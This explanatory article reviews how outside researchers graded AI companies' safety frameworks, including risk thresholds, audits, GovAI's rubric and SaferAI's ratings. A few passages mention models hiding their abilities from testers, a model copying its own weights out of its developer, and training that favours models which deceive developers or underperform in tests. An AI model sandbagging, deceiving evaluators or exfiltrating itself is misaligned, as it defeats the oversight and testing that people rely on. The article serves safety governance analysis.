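
On risk assessment, the researchers worried that tests might not elicit everything a model can do. They cite an experiment in which a model gave better answers when offered a $300,000 tip. Future models might also have an incentive to hide their abilities from testers. Anthropic had promised that at ASL-4 it would make a positive case that its models would not undermine its safety measures. Anderson-Samways and colleagues praised the promise as a precedent, but thought it might be nearly impossible to keep without better tests for deception.

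On verification, Anthropic planned to work with outside experts when designing its ASL-3 tests for misuse. The researchers wanted auditors to check the results too. They thought ASL-4 was too late to start these audits, because Anthropic defined ASL-3 models as ones that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They compared such audits with aviation, where aircraft manufacturers inspect their suppliers and government authorities inspect the manufacturers.

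They still called the policy a "compelling and brave first step", and said they had picked it because its commitments were concrete enough for other companies to learn from. A detailed policy gives reviewers more to criticise than a vague one, so a long list of gaps doesn't mean Anthropic was behind its competitors.

### How much risk a threshold allows

Anderson-Samways and colleagues examined thresholds most closely and tried to put Anthropic's wording into numbers. Anthropic's tentative definition of ASL-4 included a model that made AI the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. The researchers read this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. On that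 reading, ASL-4 would begin only when AI added about another 1% a year.

Other industries tolerate much less risk. The researchers cite a survey of limits on "societal risk", the risk of single events that kill many people. For events with 1,000 or more deaths, the highest risk that authorities would tolerate ranged from one in 10,000 to one in ten billion a year. Authorities usually also set a level that they regard as broadly acceptable, about a hundredth of the maximum.

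| Level of risk | Probability per year | On average, one event in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 misuse threshold, as the researchers read it | 10⁻² | 100 years |
| Most lenient maximum in the survey (Britain, 1991, later made ten times stricter) | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years |
| Broadly acceptable level, if the maximum is 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years |
| Strictest maximum in the survey (Czech Republic, hazardous facilities) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion years |

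The researchers tentatively suggested that ASL-4 should begin within the range of maximum tolerances, and ASL-3 at a hundredth of the value chosen for ASL-4. If a company chose 10⁻⁴ for ASL-4, it would apply ASL-3 protections from 10⁻⁶.

This comparison is imperfect because a limit for a chemical plant normally applies to the plant with its safety equipment in place, whereas the researchers apply their figures to a model before any mitigation. Anthropic's thresholds determine when stronger protections begin, so the calculation doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. The height of the threshold still matters, because a model just below the ASL-4 threshold would have only ASL-3 protections.

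It is also doubtful that anyone could tell a model with a one-in-a-million annual risk from one with ten times that risk. The researchers conceded that very low probabilities are hard to measure. They suggested using qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers, and wanted a government or industry body to eventually set a common standard.

Their objection to relative thresholds holds whatever the exact figures are. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk from other sources to 10% a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before ASL-4 applied. If better biosecurity lowered the risk from other sources, a model could move up to ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous. A company could also choose whichever published estimate of the baseline suited it. An absolute limit on the risk that AI adds would avoid these problems.

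Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication has a different weakness. The researchers found it hard to translate a model's result into a level of risk to society. In the document describing its Claude 3 models, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and set the threshold at passing half the tasks. Several observers could agree on whether a model had done that, as the British guidance recommends. The misuse threshold directly concerns the risk to society, but experts could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed it. A reviewer who checked only whether a policy sets thresholds would give credit for both.

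### Nine criteria for two policies

Jack Titus, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, compared Anthropic's RSP with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The review was a response to a request by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for comments on managing the risks of generative AI. Titus adapted nine criteria from ARC Evals' blog post and from the two policies.

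| A framework should | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the full range of catastrophic risks | Covers misuse and autonomy, but not persuasion as such | Also covers persuasion, and promises to track unknown risks |
| State how much risk the company accepts, by likelihood and severity | Does not | Does not |
| Define capability levels and thresholds clearly, with numbers if possible | Qualitative and underspecified | Qualitative and underspecified |
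| Describe evaluation procedures in detail | Impressive on autonomy, much weaker on misuse | Gives a mock scorecard, which doesn't seem to be a full list of tests |
| Commit in advance to mitigations at each threshold | Does | Does |
| Use mitigations that would actually work | Not cautious enough | Not cautious enough |
| Back the commitments with governance | Several good procedures, weakened by the emergency exception | Commendable structure of team, advisers and decision-makers |
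| Provide for regular updates | Does | Does |
| Publish most results and methods for riskier models | Promises to publish results where possible | No promise to publish scorecards, though it has released some related research |

Titus described the criteria as aspirational and found that no existing framework met all or most of them, but gave no total. A total would have been misleading because it would have given a promise of updates as much weight as effective mitigations. Titus considered the effectiveness of mitigations perhaps the most important criterion, and also the hardest to evaluate, and both companies did poorly on it.

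The main example for OpenAI was the "critical" level for autonomy, which a model could reach if it was able to copy its own weights out of the company under the prevailing security. OpenAI promised that it would then have enough mitigations to bring the risk down to "high". Titus argued that a model that can escape makes every other mitigation ineffective, and that a more robust policy would not allow a company to train or possess a model anywhere near that level. OpenAI has a partial answer, because its promise also applies when it forecasts that a model will become critical, and it could use that time to improve its security if the forecast comes early enough.

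Titus's example for Anthropic was ASL-3 security, which would make theft by states expensive but not unlikely. Titus argued that if an ASL-3 model could help cause a catastrophe, a cautious company would make theft by any attacker unlikely.

Titus nevertheless concluded that such policies are "net-positive" and deserve encouragement, mainly because some of the promises are costly, which suggests that the companies mean them. Examples are Anthropic's commitment to pause, and OpenAI's commitments to test worst-case versions of its models and to act when the risk rises in any single category. This conclusion compares the policies with having no policy, so a framework can be net-positive and still fail most of the nine criteria.

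Titus was also less confident than Anderson-Samways and colleagues that numbers would help. Because the science is so young, a company held to precise tests might focus on satisfying tests that soon go out of date instead of using its judgement about whether a model is dangerous. Reviewers who mark companies down for vague thresholds could also give full marks to a precise test of the wrong thing. Alaga and colleagues regarded Titus's criteria as the only earlier set written for safety frameworks, and aimed to go further by describing different levels of quality.

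### Scoring what companies do

*Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced the launch, on 30 April 2024, of a website that listed actions AI companies could take to improve safety and scored some of the leading companies on them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had co-written the rapid review, ran the site alone and without funding. The scorecard covered safety frameworks and also the companies' wider conduct, including how they deploy their models, their security, their internal governance and their research on keeping AI systems under control.

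The main difficulty was getting evidence. Stein-Perlman sent several companies questions that their public documents left open, such as exactly when Anthropic's policy triggers a test, whether Google can overrule Google DeepMind, and whether any level of risk would make Meta stop releasing model weights. A week later, only one person had replied, in a personal capacity and without answering any of the questions. Stein-Perlman admits in *Questions for labs* (2024) to having allowed little time and not having tried hard to get answers.

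After the questions became public, the Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds sent corrections, including two pieces of information that had not been public. Stein-Perlman then raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48%. The increase reflected better information about the company rather than an improvement in its safety. Stein-Perlman had received no substantive corrections from other companies, so their scores may have remained too low or too high.

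Stein-Perlman complained about companies that leave their commitments ambiguous or take credit for arrangements they haven't explained. One example was the trust that advises Anthropic and helps oversee it. Many people gave Anthropic credit for the trust, but public information didn't rule out that Google and Amazon, which had invested in the company, could abolish the trust. A reviewer could easily tick an item such as "has independent oversight" but would struggle to justify it.

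Stein-Perlman also hoped that Google DeepMind would soon commit to testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, name at least one threshold and its effect on deployment decisions, and plan how to argue that a model with dangerous capabilities was safe. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework set thresholds but did not assign safeguards to them, so reviewers could disagree about whether it partly met the second request.

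In May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with a new one. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and described the site as mostly a collection of information. Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. A designer of the site added that large differences between scores help readers find the parts worth reading.

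On the British list, a score of 100% means that a company's statement meets all 42 practices. It doesn't correspond to any particular chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

Companies' scores can depend heavily on which items a review includes. One category of the new scorecard covers planning, meaning whether a company is preparing for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon and for safety to be difficult. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%. In the rapid review of 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI had scored 75% and 74%, and Anthropic had been ahead of Google DeepMind. The companies had changed in the meantime, and planning is only one category, but the different items are enough to explain most of the difference in scores. The rapid review gave credit for a wide range of ordinary practices, while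 the planning category covers preparation for a scenario that worries Stein-Perlman in particular.

### What the lists left out

A company can't lose points for omitting something that isn't on the list. MIRI thought most of the British government's requests were fine, but called the lack of independent risk assessments a glaring omission. The government did suggest that companies let outsiders test their models and verify that the companies follow their scaling policies. But an outside tester can report what a model is able to do without anyone independent judging whether the overall risk is acceptable.

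Lobbying is another candidate. A reader of Stein-Perlman's questions argued that a company with slightly weaker internal governance might be more responsible if it influenced government policy for the better. Stein-Perlman agreed that companies should say more in public about their lobbying and the regulation they want, but was wary of trying to settle rumours about what they do in private.

A list of requirements is especially likely to omit something when it comes from existing practice. The British government drew partly on what some companies were already doing, and Titus drew partly on the two policies under review. Titus still found that the policies deal poorly with structural risks, which arise from the combined effect of many AI systems across society. None of the nine criteria covers this important fault. Titus compared these risks to climate change, where no single company's emissions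 cause the seas to rise.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues noticed a related problem with pausing. If one company stops development because its protections aren't ready, its customers may move to a less careful competitor, which would make the pause less effective. A reviewer who checks companies one at a time would give the careful company full marks for being ready to pause, without checking whether its competitors would pause too.

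## GovAI's rubric for grading a framework from A to F

Alaga and colleagues designed their rubric so that governments, academics and civil society groups could judge how good a company's promises are, as well as whether it has made them. A reviewer with a checklist can establish that a company has promised outside audits, but a vague promise and a demanding one may earn the same tick. The rubric names the qualities a grader should look for and describes what separates a high mark from a low one.

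### Seven criteria and 21 indicators

The rubric has seven criteria, grouped under effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Each criterion has two to four indicators, which describe the kind of evidence the grader should look for.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
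| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it would still do so if conditions changed or something went wrong | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Whether the company is able to keep its commitments | Difficulty of the commitments; competence of the developer; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Whether the company and its staff are likely to keep them | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
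| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the people who carry out the framework have the means and the standing to do it | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether the company explains its commitments clearly and fully | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationale |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether independent outsiders examine the framework and the company's compliance | Expert review; compliance audits |

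A causal pathway is the chain of events through which a commitment is supposed to prevent harm. For Anthropic's ASL-3 security, the chain is roughly that a test shows a model is becoming dangerous, training stops until the security is ready, thieves fail to get the weights, and nobody uses a stolen copy in an attack. A grader can ask how likely each step is to succeed. For example, the test might miss a dangerous ability, in which case none of the later steps would follow.

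Robustness concerns what happens when a link fails. Anthropic planned to detect misuse automatically as well as train its models to refuse, which is a redundancy in the rubric's sense. OpenAI planned safety drills, which would count as stress testing. The drills, recommended at least once a year, would let the company practise its response to a fast-moving emergency and see how it held up under business pressure.

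Compliance and empowerment are easy to confuse. A company can meet the ownership part of compliance by naming the person responsible for its framework, yet fall short on empowerment because that person lacks enough staff or the freedom to deliver bad news. For example, OpenAI's framework defines the duties of the Safety Advisory Group's chair, but the company's leadership appoints the chair and the members and can make decisions without the group.

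Some criteria conflict. A company that promises very little could score well on feasibility, because its promises are easy to keep, but badly on credibility. One that promises to keep out state-backed thieves could score well on credibility but badly on feasibility. This is a good reason to report the criteria separately, so that readers can tell a modest framework from an ambitious one.

### What the letters mean

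Graders give the framework a letter grade on each criterion, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard), based on how far it satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort behind it matches the stakes. An A means the framework meets the criterion, could hardly be improved, and reflects the effort that a possible catastrophe warrants, while an F means it falls far short in all three respects.

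The three tests can disagree. For example, no company has empirical evidence that its framework's mitigations prevent catastrophes, so every framework does poorly on that criterion. But a company that has already run every useful experiment has little room for improvement, at least for now, and has made an effort in keeping with the stakes. A grader who thinks mainly about the criterion would give its framework a lower grade than one who thinks mainly about effort. Because effort is judged against the stakes, the same text may also deserve a lower grade as models become more dangerous.

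### A rubric without grades

Alaga and colleagues did not grade Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other company. Their paper includes a table of sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks, which shows how a grader might present results.

There is no sign that anyone has since applied the rubric as designed, with its own criteria, letter grades and one of its three procedures. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) class it among the papers that propose criteria without applying them, and present their own assessment as filling that gap. They used their own 65 criteria instead of the rubric's seven. They expect frameworks that score high on their criteria to also do well on the rubric, but they did not test this by grading the frameworks both ways. The Future of Life Institute drew on the rubric's structure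 for its index but used its own panel and procedure.

One likely reason is the amount of work. To grade the three original frameworks, a grader would have to assign 21 grades after considering 63 combinations of framework and indicator. The twelve frameworks that companies had published by 2025 would require 84 grades and 252 combinations. Those twelve documents run to more than 100 pages, and for many of the indicators the grader would also need evidence that the documents don't contain.

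### Survey, Delphi study or audit

Alaga and colleagues suggest three grading procedures, which differ in who judges and what evidence they receive.

In a **survey**, the organiser sends the frameworks and the rubric to a group of experts, who grade independently. This procedure takes the fewest resources, needing only a questionnaire, a sensible choice of experts and a few hours of each expert's time. It can include many people from different fields, and the spread of their grades shows how much they disagree. But the organiser can't be sure how closely anyone has read the documents, and a letter grade without an explanation is of little use to a company that wants to improve. Averages can also mislead, because a framework that gets a B from half the experts and a D from the other half averages a C, which no expert gave it.

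A **Delphi study** starts in the same way but continues for several rounds. After each round, the organiser shows the experts an anonymous summary of the group's grades and reasons, and they may revise their own grades. Anonymity makes it easier to abandon a position and limits the influence of famous participants. Sharing reasons helps because an expert in computer security may notice a weakness that a biologist would miss. Anderson-Samways and colleagues chose their essential practices in a similar way, on a small scale.

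Three rounds on twelve frameworks would take a lot of time, since each expert would give up to 252 letter grades, and busy people drop out. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some experts move towards the majority just to finish. An organiser can guard against this by publishing the first-round grades alongside the final ones.

An **audit** replaces the panel with a few people who have access to the company. They can read internal reports and interview the staff who run the tests, so they can judge what the company does as well as what it writes. The company has to agree to this, and Stein-Perlman found that even simple questions can be hard to get answered. If only some companies agree, the public may get audited grades for the most careful firms and none for the others. An auditor also usually has to keep the evidence confidential, so readers must trust the auditor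 instead of looking up the passage behind a grade, as they can with a survey.

The procedures suit different criteria. A survey would be enough for transparency, which outsiders can grade from the published text. Credibility depends on contested technical questions, so a Delphi study, in which experts exchange reasons, would help most. An audit is nearly essential for grading compliance and empowerment. An organiser could use all three procedures on the same framework, but the grades would then rest on different kinds of evidence and would need to be labelled accordingly.

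### One criterion, three texts

External scrutiny is a good topic for trying out the rubric because all three companies wrote something about it, and METR prints the passages one after another. The example below shows how a grader might work through them, but it assigns no grades.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Audits "should" support verification | Independent third parties "will" audit | The company "will also explore" how to involve third parties |
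| What outsiders would examine | Safety measures for ASL-4 models | Test results and the corresponding mitigations | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| When | At ASL-4 | At intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group, or when the leadership or board asks | No date |
| Who has the final say on audits | Not stated | The leadership, unless the board overrules it | Not stated |
| Publication of the auditors' findings | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |

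The passages are harder to grade in context. Anthropic's remark appears in a section of early thoughts about ASL-4, which Anthropic described as a guess that later versions would update. The remark gives an opinion on what a developer of such models ought to do. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic aimed for "verifiable compliance", but most of the measures it listed for this keep the information inside the company, such as a quarterly report that must note any deficiencies and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. The main exception is its promise to publish evaluation results where possible.

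OpenAI was much more definite. Its auditors would either reproduce the test results or review the methods behind them. But OpenAI would choose when to hold audits, and it set no minimum frequency for them, though it recommended one for safety drills. In its example scenarios, an outside audit confirms the company's rating before a model is deployed, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". The audits are also narrow in scope, since an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had rated a model correctly without checking what the leadership then decided to do with it.

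Google DeepMind promised only to explore the matter, in a part of its framework about future work. It was considering whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met a test threshold, and in some cases to tell them about its plans for mitigation and the results. The other two passages don't include this possibility.

Two competent graders could score these texts differently. A grader looking for commitments would put OpenAI far ahead, because it alone said that audits would happen, and would give little credit, and almost the same amount, to Anthropic's "should" and Google DeepMind's "explore". A grader asking whether the arrangement would catch a company that wanted to hide something would mark OpenAI down heavily, because OpenAI decides when the auditors come and may keep their findings private. This would narrow the gap between OpenAI and the other two.

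Graders could also differ over Anthropic's timing. In September 2023 the company's most capable model was at ASL-2, so a grader might accept delaying full audits until the danger was greater. The rubric's test of effort against stakes supports both this reading and the view of Anderson-Samways and colleagues that the stakes are already high enough at ASL-3.

Graders could also disagree about the expert review indicator, because they have to decide for themselves what qualifies. One might count the advice that Anthropic got from ARC Evals and RAND's researchers as review by outside experts. Another might object that people who help write a document aren't independent judges of it, and that these advisers published no assessment.

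Both graders could read carefully, accept every entry in the table above, and still give grades two or three letters apart. A Delphi study would reveal their reasons, and an organiser could also reduce the gap by deciding beforehand how much credit to give a promise without a schedule.

The companies have since revised their policies. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a section on external review of its risk reports, covering how to select reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. A grader today would have much more text to assess than one sentence about ASL-4.

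### Six limitations, and the trouble with averages

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge six limitations. Grades do not translate easily into instructions for a company. Graders need considerable expertise in AI safety, and they can't measure many of the criteria objectively. The list of criteria may be incomplete. Adjacent grades can be hard to tell apart, and the rubric does not weight the criteria.

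The lack of weights does no harm if readers see all seven grades, but it becomes a problem when a journalist or an official wants one grade for each company. Someone then has to combine the seven grades, and a plain average gives each criterion equal weight. Adherence, with three criteria, would make up 43% of the result, while effectiveness and assurance, with two each, would make up 29% apiece. Credibility, the criterion for whether the framework would work at all, would count for one seventh.

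A different averaging method changes the balance again. If all 21 indicators counted equally, effectiveness would rise to 33% of the total and assurance would fall to 24%. If the seven criteria counted equally and each divided its weight evenly among its indicators, compliance audits, one of two indicators under external scrutiny, would count for 7%, and internal oversight, one of four under compliance, would count for under 4%. That difference would come only from the number of indicators under each criterion.

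Better weights wouldn't fully solve this, because averaging lets a high grade for effectiveness offset a low one for adherence, and vice versa. Suppose a framework has a 90% chance of keeping risks acceptable if the company follows it, but the company has a 10% chance of following it. At another company, both chances are 50%. Both cases average 50%, but the chance that the company follows the framework and the framework works is 9% (0.9 × 0.1) in the first and 25% (0.5 × 0.5) in the second. A very low grade for either effectiveness or adherence should pull down the overall grade, and no set of fixed weights in an average can do that properly. An organiser who needs an overall grade could instead cap it, for example at one letter above the framework's lowest grade for effectiveness or adherence.

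Assurance doesn't enter this calculation directly. Better audits help outsiders estimate the two chances, and may raise the second if the company knows somebody will check. If a framework got a high grade for assurance and a low one for effectiveness, the public would be able to see clearly that the plan is poor.

### How far judgement can be pinned down

Stelling and colleagues criticise the rubric for relying on broad terms. They argue that a criterion such as robustness identifies an important property but doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. A company with a D for robustness knows that it has a problem but may not know what to change. To address this, they gave every criterion a checklist and published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement with each score.

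This makes the results much easier to dispute, which solves part of the problem, but scoring still requires judgement. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree on whether an ambiguous passage meets an item, and that the line between a "partially" and a "moderately" addressed criterion is not always clear. They had several researchers review all the scores until few disagreements remained. But people who work together may come to read a text the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how strangers would score it.

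The finer criteria also have a drawback, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Like METR's list, their method measures whether a company has described a process, but not whether the process is any good. Under the GovAI rubric, a grader would have to consider whether a framework's thresholds were too high, and could mark it down for credibility if they were.

Graders can count a framework's promises fairly consistently, but they will often differ on the more important question of whether those promises are credible. Consistency may matter more to a regulator who must defend a decision in court. A reader who wants to know whether a framework would prevent a disaster will learn more from a range of expert opinions on credibility than from a precise count of promises. The rubric would be stronger with examples of what earns each letter, like the sample essays that examiners use. The five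 hypothetical frameworks do not provide these because they have grades but no texts.

### What outsiders can't see

Readers can assess several indicators from a published framework. The text shows whether the commitments are clear, whether the company gives its reasons, who is responsible, and how the company will make revisions. It also shows whether there are safety margins, but not whether they are wide enough. For the three indicators of credibility, the missing evidence is mostly scientific, and outside experts are as well placed as the company to supply it.

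The indicators that are hard to grade are mainly under adherence. A grader usually can't judge resources, incentives or autonomy, because frameworks rarely reveal how much money and computing power the safety team gets, whether managers' bonuses depend on launching models on time, or whether an employee who delays a launch suffers for it. An outsider would need Anthropic's accounts to know whether it could afford the pause it had promised to plan for. Monitoring is also hard to grade, because the reports that would show whether it works go to insiders.

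From a framework's text, a grader can see only that a company has promised stress tests and compliance audits. OpenAI's framework includes a plan for yearly drills, but a grader who wants to know what went wrong in the last one has to ask the company.

Outsiders can catch some breaches without any access to the company, when the promised action is public. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a promise to limit who can access the model weights. Graders working from public documents will therefore tend to underrate a company with good practices but a thin framework, and overrate one that writes a good framework but doesn't follow it. They could leave the indicators they can't check blank, which is more honest than giving a C that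 readers would take to mean the company was average.

This affects the argument that grades would start a race to the top. Alaga and colleagues argue that a common scale makes the frameworks comparable, so companies can see where they fall short and have a reason to catch up with the leader. A poor grade could hurt a company's standing with customers, recruits or regulators, and a good one would show its rivals that a stronger commitment is feasible. But this gives companies a reason to improve only what graders can see. If graders see only the text, the easiest way for a company to raise its grade is to improve the text, for example by adding a promise of quarterly audits. Audited grades would make that tactic much less effective, because the auditor would ask to see the reports from previous quarters.

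## SaferAI's two 2024 verdicts: a point-by-point comparison and a rating from 0 to 5

Unlike GovAI, which left the grading to others, SaferAI judged companies twice in 2024, first in a list of comments to OpenAI on its Preparedness Framework and then, in October, in a rating of six developers from 0 to 5. Its main complaint both times was that companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities without stating how much risk they are willing to accept.

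### What OpenAI did better than Anthropic

SaferAI did not date its comments. It cited a 2024 paper and compared OpenAI's framework only with Anthropic's, so it probably wrote them early that year, before Google DeepMind published a framework in May.

SaferAI first listed five ways OpenAI's policy improved on Anthropic's RSP. One was more frequent testing, at every twofold increase in effective compute instead of every fourfold increase. SaferAI cited research by Olsson and colleagues in which in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI thought another important ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. A threefold increase could fall entirely between two of Anthropic's tests, whereas OpenAI would test at least once during it. One example of a fivefold increase doesn't show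 that a dangerous ability would need only a threefold one. But even over a fivefold increase, Anthropic's schedule would guarantee only one test.

Two of the improvements were organisational. OpenAI planned safety drills, a dedicated technical team and a set structure for safety decisions. SaferAI hoped these would move the company towards what researchers call a high reliability organisation, one that successfully runs a complex and dangerous system. SaferAI also welcomed the board's power to overturn the chief executive's decisions.

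The remaining two concerned dangers that tests can miss or find too late. OpenAI promised to look for risks outside its four categories, which SaferAI valued because an evaluation can only detect a danger that somebody has thought of. OpenAI also planned to forecast how risks grow as models get larger. With a good forecast, a company could avoid training a dangerous model instead of discovering the danger afterwards.

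### Ten suggestions

SaferAI then suggested ten changes.

| Suggestion | SaferAI's reason or proposal |
|---|---|
| Link capability levels to the likelihood and severity of harm | Society cares about the risk itself, and other industries already work this way |
| Put outsiders on the Safety Advisory Group | Would reduce the company's blind spots |
| Measure safety culture | Could borrow methods from nuclear safety |
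| Share reports of incidents with other developers | Would help companies improve their safety practices |
| Lower the thresholds for most risks | "High" and "critical" often start much too late |
| Set more detailed and ambitious security goals | Should depend on who might try to steal the model |
| Explain how mitigations work during training | Some methods might only hide the danger |
| Publish evaluation results where possible | Anthropic's promise could serve as a minimum |
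| Describe what makes a test a good guide to risk | Developers might otherwise rely on tests that are easy to game |
| Plan for improvements made after training | Anthropic's three-monthly tests could serve as a model |

SaferAI objected most bluntly to the thresholds, calling it unacceptable that OpenAI could train a model able to help an undergraduate make a biological weapon while OpenAI's security stayed the same. OpenAI had promised to tighten security for such a model, but not to stop training if the tighter security wasn't ready in time.

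SaferAI proposed specific security levels to fill this gap. Before training a "medium" model, OpenAI would need security as good as Google's, so that only attackers backed by a state could steal the weights. Before training a "high" model, it would need military-grade security that could stop even a state spending billions on the theft. SaferAI borrowed Anthropic's idea of specifying which attackers the security must stop, but asked for more than Anthropic had promised at ASL-3, where theft by a state only had to be expensive.

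The most technical suggestion concerned what happens when a model fails a test partway through training. If a test showed that a model had reached "critical", OpenAI's engineers could go back to the last saved copy, change the mix of training data, and continue until a new version no longer triggered the test. SaferAI called this the naive method and warned that the changes might be superficial, because it is hard to change a model's underlying abilities late in training. It also warned that engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that is merely good at passing the test.

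SaferAI gave examples of how this could go wrong. A model just below the threshold in every category could have combined abilities that make it more dangerous than a model just above the threshold in one. The method might also favour models that do worse in tests than in real use, including models that deceive their developers.

SaferAI described two alternatives. One was machine unlearning, which aims to remove a particular ability from a model. The other was to forecast when a model would cross a threshold, so that engineers could build in the mitigations from the start of the final training run. SaferAI thought forecasting was more promising but said both needed further research. Anthropic's promise to pause doesn't avoid the problem either. A pause gives the company time, but its engineers still have to choose a method for making the model safer before resuming training.

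SaferAI preferred Anthropic's text on three points: its promise to publish results, its description of the attackers Anthropic had to keep out, and its regular tests for improvements after training. Users and developers keep finding better ways to prompt a model, fine-tune it or connect it to tools. SaferAI expected that within a year of a model's release, these techniques would probably be better than anything the original testers had tried. A model safely below a threshold at release might therefore rise above it without any change to its weights.

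### From capabilities to risks

The first suggestion on SaferAI's list was for OpenAI to use scenarios to connect a model's capabilities to the harm they could cause. OpenAI had described what a model could do at each level, but had not estimated how likely or how severe the resulting harm would be. The suggestion became the basis of SaferAI's later ratings.

In SaferAI's example, an employee leaks a fully trained model, and a terrorist uses it to create a new biological threat that kills 1% of the population. OpenAI could estimate the chance of a leak from the records of software companies of similar value. For the later steps, it could ask experts for estimates based on test results, perhaps in a Delphi study. SaferAI thought even an estimate with a tenfold range, such as 0.1% to 1%, would be helpful.

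If the population is the whole world, about 8 billion people, 1% is 80 million deaths. A 0.1% chance of that outcome corresponds to 80,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 800,000. The range is wide, but even the lower figure is far above the thousands of deaths that are enough to count as a catastrophe under Anthropic's policy. A company could conclude from this estimate that the scenario deserves attention, without knowing which end of the range is right.

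### Who made the ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings of whole companies on 2 October 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate the AI industry. Chow reports that SaferAI's main funders are Founders Pledge, a non-profit linked to the technology industry, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted to set a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk, and described the ratings as a stopgap until governments do their own assessments.

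Campos also hoped the ratings would pressure companies to improve their internal processes. Another aim, according to the ratings site as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, is to make private developers more accountable. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio endorsed the project, arguing that companies should not "grade their own homework".

SaferAI designed its criteria to be compatible with the European Union's AI Act and with the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries' joint initiative on AI. A company that improved its rating might therefore find it easier to meet later rules. But the OECD's profile *Siméon Campos* lists SaferAI's founder as a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, which write international and European standards. SaferAI was therefore judging companies by an approach it was also promoting in the standards bodies, and a company that disagreed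 with the approach would have scored badly for that reason alone.

### Three dimensions

SaferAI found that none of the three original frameworks explicitly referred to the literature on risk management, which other industries have been refining for decades. It based its ratings on that literature and organised them under three headings.

| Dimension | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Study known dangers, let testers search freely for new ones, and work out how each could lead to harm |
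| Risk tolerance and analysis | State how much risk is acceptable, derive capability thresholds and mitigation objectives from that level, and test models reliably enough to notice when they cross a threshold |
| Risk mitigation | Turn the objectives into specific measures, and provide evidence that the measures are sufficient |

A mitigation objective is a result that a company's protections must achieve, such as keeping out a certain kind of thief. The measures are how the company achieves it, such as limiting which employees can copy the weights. SaferAI separated the two so that a company would have to explain why its measures were enough.

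Under mitigation, SaferAI looked for security measures, deployment measures and what it called assurance properties. These are features of a model that would give enough confidence in its safety once capability tests no longer could, for instance because the model had become able to hide its abilities.

Chow's summary of the method leaves out risk tolerance, which SaferAI considered the most important part. The article also originally said that SaferAI had red-teamed the models itself, which had to be corrected. SaferAI assessed the companies' procedures, so a low score did not mean it had found a company's model dangerous.

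### The scores

SaferAI rated companies' risk management from 0 (non-existent) to 5 (strong). Scores above 4 counted as "strong", and no company came close to that.

| Company | SaferAI's label | Score out of 5 | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate | 2.2 | 44% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | About 1.4 (inferred) | About 28% |
| OpenAI | Weak | Between about 1.3 and 1.7 (inferred) | 25% to 33% |
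| Meta | Very weak | 0.7 | 14% |
| Mistral AI | Very weak | No figure in press reports | |
| xAI | Very weak | 0 | 0% |

The inferred figures come from press coverage of SaferAI's next edition, in July 2025. TIME gave Meta's earlier score as 14%, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's earlier score was twice Meta's, or about 28%. OpenAI scored 33% in the new edition. According to TIME, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than before, so OpenAI's earlier score was at most 33%. Meta gained eight points and was one of the two companies that improved the most, so OpenAI's earlier score was at least 25%.

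These figures don't show which company came second in 2024, because OpenAI's possible range includes Google DeepMind's approximate score. The best evidence is TIME's statement that OpenAI had "overtaken Google as second place", which implies that Google DeepMind had been ahead. The gap was probably small. If Google DeepMind had 28%, OpenAI could have been at most three percentage points behind, or 0.15 on the scale of 0 to 5. SaferAI also gave both companies the same label, so little can be concluded from their order.

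Anthropic's lead is larger. Its score was more than 50% higher than Google DeepMind's and at least a third higher than OpenAI's. Even so, Anthropic received less than half of the available points.

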